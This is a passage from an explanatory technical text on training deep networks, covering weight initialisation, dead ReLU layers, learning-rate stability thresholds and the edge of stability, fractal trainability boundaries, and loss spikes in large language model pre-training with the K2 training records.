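He and colleagues compared the two variances on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For the Glorot rule they used its equal-width form, v = 1/n. A 22-layer network trained under both rules, although its error began to fall earlier with 2/n. They then built a 30-layer network by adding sixteen convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, to a 14-layer one. This deeper network trained with 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n, and more training didn't help. When they monitored the gradients in the stalled network, they found them vanishing, as the calculation predicts.

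The calculation also explains why a team at Oxford could not train its deeper VGG image networks unless they started from the weights of a trained shallower network. The team had drawn the starting weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. For one VGG network with ten convolutional layers, Kaiming He and colleagues computed that their rule would require standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059. With 0.01 in every layer, the gradient that reaches the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than with their rule.

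However, starting weights that let a network train don't necessarily make it accurate. The 30-layer network misclassified 38.56% of the test photographs, compared with 33.82% for the 14-layer one. In these experiments, the variance of the starting weights determined whether the 30-layer network trained at all, but it barely affected the 14-layer network, which had an error of 33.90% under the Glorot rule.

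The factor of 1 per layer is also only an average over random draws of the weights, and a single draw can be far from it. For normally distributed weights with variance 2/n, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the combined factor still has mean 1, but its variance is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1. This is 0.64 for 30 layers of 300 units, but about 190,000 for 30 layers of 10 units, so in the narrower network most draws give a signal that is far too small and a few give an enormous one. *How to Start Training* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2018) proves that fully connected networks avoid this problem if the sum of 1/width over all layers stays constant as the network gets deeper. That sum is 0.1 in the wide example and 3 in the narrow one.

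### Networks that start dead

A narrow ReLU network may also start out unable to learn because of the signs of its weights. A unit is inactive on an input if its sum y is negative, since ReLU then outputs zero. If all the units in a layer are inactive on an input, no information about that input reaches the later layers.

The probability is easy to calculate for a single nonzero input, with zero biases and symmetric random weights. Each unit is inactive with probability ½, so a layer of n units is wholly inactive with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The signal gets through L such layers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴸ, and the chance that some layer blocks it is

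1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴸ

For width 2 and depth 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. For width 10 and depth 10, it gives 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰, or about 1%. Making a weight larger doesn't change its sign, so the variance of the weights does not appear in the formula, and the He rule, which sets that variance, gives no protection.

If a layer outputs zero for every input, gradient descent can't change that, because the gradient of the error is zero for the layer's own weights and all earlier weights. Later biases can still change, but the later layers receive the same values for every input, so the network can only learn a constant. The best constant is the mean of the desired outputs for squared error and the median for absolute error. Do and colleagues' theorem on missed global minima relies on a milder form of this effect, in which only a few units are inactive.

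Lu and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained ten-layer networks of width 2 on the target |x|, with inputs spread evenly between −√3 and √3. About 90% of the networks ended up computing the constant 0.87, the mean of |x| over that range. The formula gives 92% for one input, counting only nine layers because the output layer has no ReLU and so can't block the signal. The results were similar for three initialisation rules, including Glorot's and He's, and for eight optimisers, including SGD and Adam. Two hidden units can represent |x| exactly, so every network could have reached zero loss with the right weights, but the collapsed networks stayed at a loss of 0.25.

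In *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, Chen, Hao and He (2021) repeated the test with 1,000 starts for each target. Under the He rule, between 3.2% and 5.6% of networks with ten hidden layers of width 2 avoided collapse, depending on the target. With twenty hidden layers of width 4, 22.9% did. Redrawing some of the weights up to eight times before training, as they propose, raised the share to 98.9% for the networks of width 4, but only to about 39% for |x| at width 2. They warn that too many redraws leave almost all the weights positive, so ReLU has no negative values to remove and the network becomes linear. Even the networks that avoided collapse could end in a poor local minimum.

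With many inputs, a network is dead only if no input gets through. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, bound the probability that at least one does:

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᴸ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n² − n))^(L − 1)

The lower bound is the single-input probability, because a network that is alive for one input counts as alive. The upper bound is based only on the dead layers that Cheridito and colleagues analysed, in which every weight and bias is negative. When the biases are zero, only the n² weights need to be negative, so the exponent becomes −n². At width 2 and depth 10, the probability of a live network is between 5.6% and 56%. At width 10 and the same depth, it is at least 99%.

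Rister and Rubin tested the bounds by drawing 1,024 networks for each combination of width, up to 15, and depth, up to 256, and feeding them 1,024 random inputs. The measured probabilities always lay between the bounds and moved towards the lower one as the networks became deeper, so the single-input formula is a good approximation for deep networks.

A modest increase in width compensates for a large increase in depth. Solving the lower bound for n shows that 14 units per layer keep a 100-layer network alive with at least 99% probability, and that 17 units are enough for 1,000 layers. For convolutional networks, Rister and Rubin's lower bound depends on the number of filters (the sets of weights that a layer applies across the image). The convolutional layers in the ImageNet experiment had at least 64 filters each, so the chance of a dead start was negligible. The 30-layer network under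 the Glorot rule stalled because its signal and gradients were too small.

### How the overall scale affects what a network learns

The variance rules keep the signal at a steady size, but the whole network can still start with larger or smaller weights. This choice affects how far the hidden units move from their starting state and can change the function that training finds, even when the training loss reaches zero.

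A network small enough to solve exactly shows how this happens. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four hidden units without an activation function or biases. Two hidden units receive only x₁ and the other two only x₂. All the input weights start at s. In each pair, one output weight starts at s and the other at −s, so their contributions cancel and the network initially outputs zero, whatever s is. The only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a desired output of 2.

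The network always computes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ for some coefficients, and any pair with 2c₁ + c₂ = 2 gives zero loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights of the unit that adds to the output grow by a factor of e^(τx), where x is that unit's input in the training example. Those of its partner shrink by the same factor. The quantity τ starts at zero and rises until the example fits. This gives

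c₁ = s²·(e^(4τ) − e^(−4τ)) and c₂ = s²·(e^(2τ) − e^(−2τ))

Solving for τ at four starting scales gives these results:

| Starting scale s | c₁ | c₂ | Largest growth of a hidden unit's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | about 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | about 100-fold |

All four networks fit the training example perfectly, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first outputs 0.40 and the last outputs 0.01.

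With large starting weights, the output is so sensitive to each weight that tiny changes are enough to fit the data. The hidden units barely change, and the solution is close to that of a network treated as linear in its weights. Researchers call this lazy training, and the convergence proofs for very wide networks rely on it. With small starting weights, the hidden units must grow a lot before the output is large enough. They grow exponentially, and those attached to the larger input, x₁, grow faster and end up dominating. The network has then learned new internal features, meaning that its hidden units treat the two inputs very differently than they did at the start.

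Which result is better depends on the intended function. If that function uses only x₁, the small start comes much closer to it, but if it is 0.8·x₁ + 0.4·x₂, the large start gives the correct function. A very small start also slows training, because the weights begin close to a saddle point at zero.

### Normalisation layers and skip connections

Modern networks depend less on a careful choice of variance, because they contain parts that keep the signal at a reasonable size. One is batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. It takes the values a unit computes across a mini-batch, before its activation, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift.

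Doubling all of a unit's input weights also doubles its values and their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The forward signal therefore has the same size after each normalisation whether the starting weights had variance 1/n or 2/n. Subtracting the mean also protects against dead layers, because some of a unit's centred values are positive and pass through ReLU unless the unit gives the same value for the whole batch.

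In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, batch normalisation let deep and narrow networks escape collapse and fit the target with a small error. SELU, an activation that doesn't turn negative values into zero, also worked. Weight normalisation, which only rewrites each weight vector as a length and a direction, failed. So did dropout, which sets random units to zero during training and so adds more zeros. In Rister and Rubin's experiments, batch normalisation kept the networks alive but didn't raise the share of inputs that got through all the layers. That share rose considerably when they changed the sign of all the weights in any layer that blocked more than half of the remaining inputs.

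In a network with batch normalisation, the starting scale still affects training, but less directly. If multiplying a unit's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, the slopes with respect to those weights become 10 times smaller. A gradient step is then 10 times shorter and acts on weights that are 10 times larger, so the relative change is 100 times smaller. Starting with larger weights therefore works like using a smaller learning rate for them.

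In a residual network, skip connections make each layer compute x + F(x) instead of F(x). If F is dead, x still passes forward and the gradient still passes back through the skip connection. Rister and Rubin note that skip connections prevent one dead layer from disabling everything after it, though individual units can still die.

Residual networks also need a suitable starting scale. If F(x) has the same mean square as x, and its random weights make the cross terms cancel, then x + F(x) has twice the mean square of x. After 30 such layers, the signal's mean square grows by a factor of about 10⁹. Multiplying each F by 1/√30 at the start reduces the total growth to (1 + 1/30)³⁰, or about 2.7. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, with the right scaling, residual networks also avoid the extreme variation between draws that affects narrow fully connected networks. *Farkas layers* (2019) describes FixUp,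 a method that scales the starting weights according to the network's structure and lets it train with large learning rates.

### What still depends on the start

Recent theoretical work has found that the starting weights can matter even when training is certain to reach the right solution eventually. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyse a two-layer linear network trained with the cross-entropy loss, as a simplified model of the last layers of a classifier. To make the equations tractable, they use a special family of starting weights built from tables of +1 and −1. From these weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps always approaches the same symmetric arrangement, in which the directions representing the classes are equally far apart.

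The cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's outputs grow, so a run with an unfavourable start can stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time. With eight or more classes, some runs move away from the right arrangement before they approach it. Garrod and colleagues show that small random starting weights steer training away from the saddle points that slow it, which explains why practitioners rarely see this behaviour. The model has no nonlinear activation between its layers, so the guarantee that training eventually reaches the right arrangement doesn't carry over to deep ReLU networks.

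Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, identify three basic properties that make training hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback in the updates. They argue that removing these properties would change how networks learn, so some of the difficulty may be permanent. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't estimate how much the starting weights matter for any particular network. If everyone used the same starting weights, that part of training would be repeatable, but the trained network would still depend on which weights they chose.

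## How the learning rate separates stable from divergent training

Even with a good initialisation that gives the network usable slopes, training can fail if each step is too long. The longest safe step depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes.

### The threshold on a single curve

Take the loss λx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0 and the same curvature λ everywhere. Its slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

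x ← x − η·λx = (1 − ηλ)·x

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement of x from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, x jumps across the minimum at each step but lands closer to it. If ηλ is above 2, meaning λ is greater than 2/η, x lands further away on the other side at each step, and the loss grows without bound. The descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls if the curvature stays below 2/η, and for a quadratic loss this condition is also necessary.

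*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the threshold with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The limit on the learning rate η for the steep direction is 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by −0.8, and 20 steps shrink the distance to about 1% of its starting value. At η = 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and 20 steps make the distance 38 times larger. The flat direction converges at both rates, but the whole run diverges at η = 0.11 because divergence in one direction is enough.

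The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Near any setting of the weights, the loss is roughly quadratic, so with learning rate η one would expect training to become unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

### A loss with two weights

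The sharpness of a real network changes as the weights move, and a loss with two weights is enough to show what follows from that:

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, but the minima differ in sharpness. At a minimum the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 9.1 at (3, ⅓). With e = w₁w₂ − 1 for the error, one step is

w₁ ← w₁ − η·e·w₂ and w₂ ← w₂ − η·e·w₁

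Both runs start at (3, 0.4), where the loss is 0.02 and the sharpness is about 9.2. With η = 0.2, the threshold is 10. The loss falls from the first step, and the run ends at a nearby minimum with a sharpness of about 9.0. With η = 0.25, the threshold is 8, which is below the starting sharpness, and the run goes differently. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient descent would reach from each point if it continued with tiny steps.

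| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Sharpness of the nearby minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 9.06 |
| 1 | 2.980 | 0.250 | 0.033 | 9.04 |
| 2 | 2.996 | 0.440 | 0.051 | 9.01 |
| 4 | 2.981 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 8.87 |
| 6 | 2.940 | 0.578 | 0.244 | 8.55 |
| 8 | 2.853 | 0.645 | 0.352 | 7.98 |
| 9 | 2.717 | 0.046 | 0.382 | 7.65 |
| 12 | 2.629 | 0.560 | 0.111 | 6.90 |
| 16 | 2.571 | 0.434 | 0.007 | 6.72 |
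| 20 | 2.563 | 0.400 | 0.0003 | 6.72 |

The loss rises almost twentyfold and then falls to zero at a flatter minimum. A line of algebra explains why. Squaring the two updates and subtracting gives

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²) · old (w₁² − w₂²)

This difference would stay constant if the steps were tiny, but with larger steps every overshoot reduces it, and a smaller difference means a flatter minimum. The first step reduces it by 0.25%, and the tenth, when the error is large, reduces it by 4.8%. The curvature at the nearby minimum drops below the threshold of 8 at step 8, and the oscillation starts to die out soon after.

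With η = 0.5, the same start diverges. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.25, 2.9, 12.5, 33 and 477, and after six steps it is above three million. Stable minima still exist, since some are flatter than the threshold, which is now 4, but the run overshoots too far to reach one. At the third step the error exceeds √2/η, or about 2.8. Above that limit, the factor 1 − η²e² is below −1, so each step increases the size of the difference instead of reducing it.

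### The edge of stability

The two-weight run ends with a sharpness of 6.7, well below the threshold of 8, because nothing in this loss makes the sharpness rise again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a gap is common in matrix factorisation, of which the two-weight loss is the smallest case. In deep networks, the sharpness usually ends much closer to 2/η.

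Cohen, Kaur and colleagues studied how sharpness changes during training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the exact gradient over all the data. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a learning rate so small that training would become unstable only above a sharpness of 600. The sharpness rose for almost all of training but did not reach that threshold. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

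At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods while fluctuating from step to step. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks.

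They also cut the learning rate 6,000 steps into a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The higher rate had been limiting the sharpness, which immediately started to rise again until it reached 300.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but makes training slow. In one comparison with the cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps at a rate that stayed below the threshold and 1,000 at a larger one. For a VGG image network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that training would follow with infinitely small steps, so a constant learning rate would have to be below 0.0009 to stay under the threshold. Sharpening is weaker in wider networks, which fits the theorems about very wide networks, where the weights hardly need to move. Nobody has explained why sharpening happens in general.

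A sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, is a poor predictor of divergence. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above this threshold in a small transformer while training continued normally. The curvature along the step the run took was equal to 2/η.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant, so it predicts that the oscillation grows forever. In 2023 Alex Damian and colleagues showed that the next term in the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes, explains why the growth stops.

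Suppose that the weights jump back and forth between w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu, where w̄ is the centre, u the steepest direction and x the size of the swing. The average loss at these two points is approximately

L(w̄) + (x²/2)·S(w̄)

where S is the sharpness. Over two steps the centre moves down the slope of this average. It therefore moves towards a lower loss and also towards a lower sharpness, and the pull towards lower sharpness grows with the square of the swing. One can picture a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley that widens in one direction. Each bounce pushes it a little towards the wider part.

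Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, completes the loop with an equation for the swing:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)·x

Each training step advances time by η. When the sharpness is above the threshold, the swing grows, which pushes the sharpness down. Once the sharpness falls below the threshold, the swing shrinks until it no longer pushes the sharpness down, and progressive sharpening raises it again. The same effect shrinks w₁² − w₂² in the two-weight example, but the loop runs only once there because the example has no progressive sharpening.

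### The central flow

The exact path of an oscillating run is hard to analyse, but its average is much smoother. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the averaged path with a differential equation they call the central flow. When a single direction is at the threshold, it reads

dw̄/dt = −η·[∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2)·∇S(w̄)]

Here one unit of time is one training step, and σ² is the average squared size of the swing. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value that keeps it from rising further.

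A small example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows how this works. The loss is

½·(y + x)·x² − ε·(x + y)

with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.3. The floor of the valley lies near x = 0, and its sharpness is y. The slope of the loss in y is x²/2 − ε. While x is close to zero, y rises by about 0.003 per step, so the valley gets sharper. At y = 2/0.3, or about 6.67, x starts to oscillate. The rise in y stops when the average of x² reaches 2ε = 0.02, which means that x jumps about 0.14 to either side.

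Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on several practical architectures and found that it accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves over long stretches of training. The loss along the flow falls steadily, and oscillation adds the bumps seen in the actual loss curve. They say that their derivation is informal.

Several papers from 2026 try to justify it more rigorously. Berthier assumes that the loss consists of a steep valley plus a small perturbation of size ε and lets ε go to zero. Three timescales then separate: the swing takes a step or two, the feedback loop about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, the last two are 100 and 10,000 steps. The analysis yields the central flow as the leading term. But it doesn't bound the error, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume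 that the averaged path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which fails in some artificial examples.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod and derive equations for the rod's centre and length. They prove that these equations give the correct threshold on quadratics and a stable oscillation on the curve Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4. Direct calculation confirms that gradient descent on this curve alternates between +δ and −δ forever if δ² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With S = 10, Q = 1 and η = 0.25, δ is about 1.41, so the run neither settles nor diverges. Marion's model does not need to assume that the sharpness stays near the threshold, because its equations imply it, but its derivation drops higher-order terms and does not apply to quadratic losses.

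*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) starts instead from a function of two consecutive settings w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The slopes of this function are zero exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two, and comparing consecutive steps gives the threshold 2/η. In a later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), Regis and Chewi derive the central flow and a corrected rod flow from this function and extend them to Adam and AdamW.

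Full theorems exist for altered versions of the problem. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves that training oscillates at the edge of stability and drifts towards flatter minima when every step has the same length, whatever the size of the gradient, or when gradient descent runs on the square root of the loss. Both proofs need a small η and occasional tiny random changes to the weights.

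The explanation may also be incomplete. In *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, Wang and Garg (2026) study a generalisation of gradient descent that measures distances differently at each point. A suitably rescaled sharpness again hovers just above 2/η, but the usual argument no longer explains why, because the slope of the sharpness has an extra term. Either the extra term doesn't matter in practice or a more general mechanism explains the behaviour.

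### Momentum, batch size and Adam

All of this concerns plain gradient descent with exact gradients. Most practical methods shift the threshold, and for momentum the shift is easy to calculate. Polyak momentum adds β times the previous move to each step. On the quadratic this gives

next x = x − ηλx + β·(x − previous x)

At the edge of divergence, x flips sign at every step without changing size, so the next and previous values are both −x. Substituting these values into the momentum update gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. With β = 0.9, the threshold is 3.8/η, almost twice the threshold without momentum, because each step includes part of the previous step, which points the opposite way and shortens it. Nesterov momentum, a variant that measures the slope after applying the momentum, has the threshold (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 1.36/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of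 momentum and found that the sharpness rose to the corresponding threshold and levelled off there.

On a steady slope, momentum with β = 0.9 also makes each step ten times as long. Plain gradient descent would need ten times the learning rate to move as fast, which would lower its curvature threshold to 0.2/η. The threshold for Polyak momentum is 3.8/η, so at equal speed on gentle slopes it remains stable at up to 19 times the curvature.

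Small batches narrow the stable range, because a batch can be much steeper than the average. Suppose that all examples have their minimum at x = 0, but one in five has curvature 50 and the rest have none. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch training is stable up to η = 0.2. With one example per batch and η = 0.1, a steep example multiplies x by −4 and the others leave it unchanged, so x grows without bound. If s² is the variance of the curvature between examples (400 here) and B is the batch size, each step multiplies the average of x² by

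(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B

This is below 1 only if η is less than 2λ/(λ² + s²/B):

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| All data | 0.20 |

Larger batches allow a higher learning rate at first, but the gain stops once the average curvature sets the limit.

The sharpness levels off at a fixed value with exact gradients, but not in real networks trained with SGD. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2019 that larger learning rates and smaller batches both kept the sharpness lower during training, which is the direction the toy calculation suggests. Cohen, Damian and colleagues leave a central flow for mini-batch training as an open question.

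Adam divides each weight's step by √v, so its stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling, which researchers call the preconditioned sharpness, rather than on the plain sharpness. If v stayed fixed, Adam would be Polyak momentum with a learning rate of (1 − β₁)η, so the formula above gives a threshold of (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η). With the usual β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η.

But v changes during training, which gives Adam a second way to return to stability. A growing oscillation produces larger gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that it adapts its steps to the local curvature in this way while also moving towards regions where it can take larger steps. Adam can still diverge because v is an average over past gradients and responds slowly to sudden changes.

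### Warm-up

Many training runs use warm-up, which means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it over the first few hundred or thousand steps. A low rate raises the threshold 2/η, so the run can begin in a sharp region where the full rate would make training diverge. As the rate rises, the threshold falls, and the feedback between oscillation and sharpness can move the weights to flatter regions.

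On the two-weight loss, a run from (3, 0.4) diverges within a few steps at a constant rate of 0.5. With a warm-up that starts at 0.25 and adds 0.01 after every step until the rate reaches 0.5, the loss rises to 2.4 at step 7, falls below 0.00001 by step 11 and keeps falling. The run ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 2.9, below the threshold of 4 for a rate of 0.5. The large temporary rise in the loss shows that this warm-up is still fast. A slower one gives the sharpness more time to fall before the rate increases further.

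A low initial learning rate also helps when training with Adam. The size of Adam's first steps hardly depends on the size of the gradients, and v, its running average of squared gradients, is still based on only a few steps. The low rate limits the damage from these poorly scaled updates.

Warm-up can't guarantee stability later in the run. Progressive sharpening may bring the weights back to the threshold at any time. A learning rate that was safe after warm-up also may not be safe with new data or a different batch size.

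### The border between training and divergence

On a quadratic, a single threshold separates the learning rates at which training converges from those at which it diverges. For a neural network, the boundary can be far more complicated. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped it in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* by training the same small network millions of times.

The network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 tanh units and one output, with 272 weights. It trained on 272 random examples, using full-batch gradient descent on the mean squared error for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps. Every run used the same starting weights and data. The only hyperparameters that varied were the two learning rates, one for each layer. Each image of the map covered a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of learning-rate pairs, which required about 17 million runs. Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the border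 by a factor of two, trained a new grid, and repeated this about 50 times.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) scales the loss to start at 1 and counts a run as converged if its last 20 losses average less than 1. This test is lenient, since a run that barely improves passes it.

The border between settings that trained and settings that diverged was fractal. Magnifying it kept revealing new detail, with the two kinds of settings intermingled, over more than ten orders of magnitude. The border was also fractal for ReLU units, for a network without a nonlinearity, for a single training example, and for a map with the average starting weight on one axis. It remained fractal for mini-batches of 16, although Sohl-Dickstein had expected their noise to blur the fine structure.

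Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which parts of the border to magnify, and says this biases the images. The border can't be fractal where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, because only the output layer trains there and the problem becomes linear regression, whose behaviour is known exactly.

Torkamandi looked for the same structure in a transformer with 95,973 weights that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Torkamandi trained it with Adam in batches of 256, using one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. A run counted as converged if its recent losses averaged below 0.4, were at least 0.1 lower than its early ones and varied little. A region of reliable training again had a ragged border, with similar patterns at grid spacings from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹¹.

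The box dimension measures how ragged such a border is. It is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for one so tangled that it fills the area. Torkamandi's values ran from 1.54 to 1.98, and he gives a range of 1.17 to 1.98 for Sohl-Dickstein's maps. The values near 2 need some caution, because random speckle would also have a dimension of about 2. Torkamandi's border separates good runs from poor ones, which is a weaker distinction than the one between bounded and divergent runs.

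Such borders don't require a complicated network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, used one weight and a quadratic with ripples:

x² + 0.2·cos(2πx/0.1)

Liu ran 1,000 steps from x = 1 at learning rates between 0 and 1.5, on grids of up to four billion intervals. The boundary between learning rates that gave bounded runs and those that gave divergent ones had a dimension of 0.996, where 1 is the maximum for points on a line. The two kinds of run intermingle only at rates above 1. Below 1 no run can diverge, because far from the minimum the x² term pulls x back more strongly than the ripples can push it away.

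This happens because small differences grow quickly. The ripples are shallow, but they make the slope change so rapidly that at a learning rate just above 1, a single step can multiply a tiny difference in x by up to 800. Two runs whose learning rates differ by one part in a billion can be in different ripples within four steps, and one may then escape while the other stays bounded. When Liu varied the height and spacing of the added ripples, the fractal border appeared at about the point where the loss stopped being convex. Liu also found a fractal border when the quadratic was instead multiplied by a cosine, which makes it non-convex at any strength.

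*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) presents a related map that varies the starting weights instead of the learning rates. The map shows where training ends up from each start, with divergence as one possible outcome.

How much we can learn from neighbouring runs also depends on the box dimension D. The share of settings within a distance d of the border is proportional to d^(2 − D). With a smooth border (D = 1), specifying the learning rates ten times more precisely leaves a tenth of the doubtful settings in doubt. With D = 1.55, the value Torkamandi quotes for the mini-batch map, more than a third remain in doubt, and with D = 1.98 about 95% do.

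Well inside the stable region, runs at nearby learning rates are a good guide to whether a run will diverge. Near the border, success at learning rates of 0.0100 and 0.0102 doesn't guarantee success at 0.0101. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best-performing hyperparameters are typically close to the edge of instability, so people who tune for the fastest training tend to end up where nearby runs are least informative.

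## Loss spikes and failed runs in large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Pre-training, the main stage, can take weeks on thousands of processors, so developers can't train the full model millions of times to map which learning rates are stable. Instead, they choose the settings using small models, then start one big run and watch the loss. The loss often falls smoothly for a long time and then jumps within a few steps. Most of these loss spikes go away by themselves, but some ruin the run unless somebody intervenes.

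### How developers detect a spike

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published detailed records of its training runs. *K2-V2* (2025) covers a model with 70 billion weights, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights.

A monitor checks a sliding window of recent steps and restarts the run only if every loss in the window is above a floor and the highest exceeds a higher limit. For the 375-billion-parameter model, the window was ten steps, the floor 0.97 and the limit 1.2. The run therefore continues through a single noisy step, because the other losses are below the floor, and through a slightly raised plateau that stays below the limit. But fixed thresholds suit only one range of losses. The normal loss was about 0.88 at the end of that run's first phase, but after a change of training data it still averaged 0.98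 at the end of the second, so a floor of 0.97 would no longer have filtered out normal losses.

To count spikes afterwards, the team used a score that adapts to the run:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from the rolling median, where "recent" means the last 1% of the run's length. Multiplying MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps.

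A narrow spike in the largest model lasted one step. The loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, an increase about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued as before. A wide spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had not recovered after 433. The K2-V2 developers restarted the run from step 82,001, and the spike did not recur. Restarting from an earlier step wastes computation, so they let narrow spikes pass and intervened only for wide ones.

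### The K2 training records

K2-V2 trained for 1.25 million steps on about 12 trillion tokens. The vast majority of its loss spikes fell in the first 40% of training. The paper *K2-V2* gives no total, but full counts exist for the later models. In the table, "discarded" spikes happened during stretches of training that the developers abandoned by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. A rollback is a return of more than 250 steps, so it goes back past the latest checkpoint.

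| Model (weights) | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share in first 40% | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
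| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The 32-billion model is the closest in design to K2-V2, but only about half of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 40% for an even spread. The K2 Team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. K2-V2's rate fell along a cosine curve, while the rate for the five larger K2-Horizon models stayed at its peak throughout pre-training. The 0.9-billion model, the only one in the newer family with a falling rate, had 91% of its spikes early. This fits the stability threshold 2/η, which rises as the learning rate η falls. But no two of these runs differ only in their schedule, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The 0.9-billion model, for example, is also the smallest and was trained on the fewest tokens.

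### What triggers a spike and what makes a run susceptible

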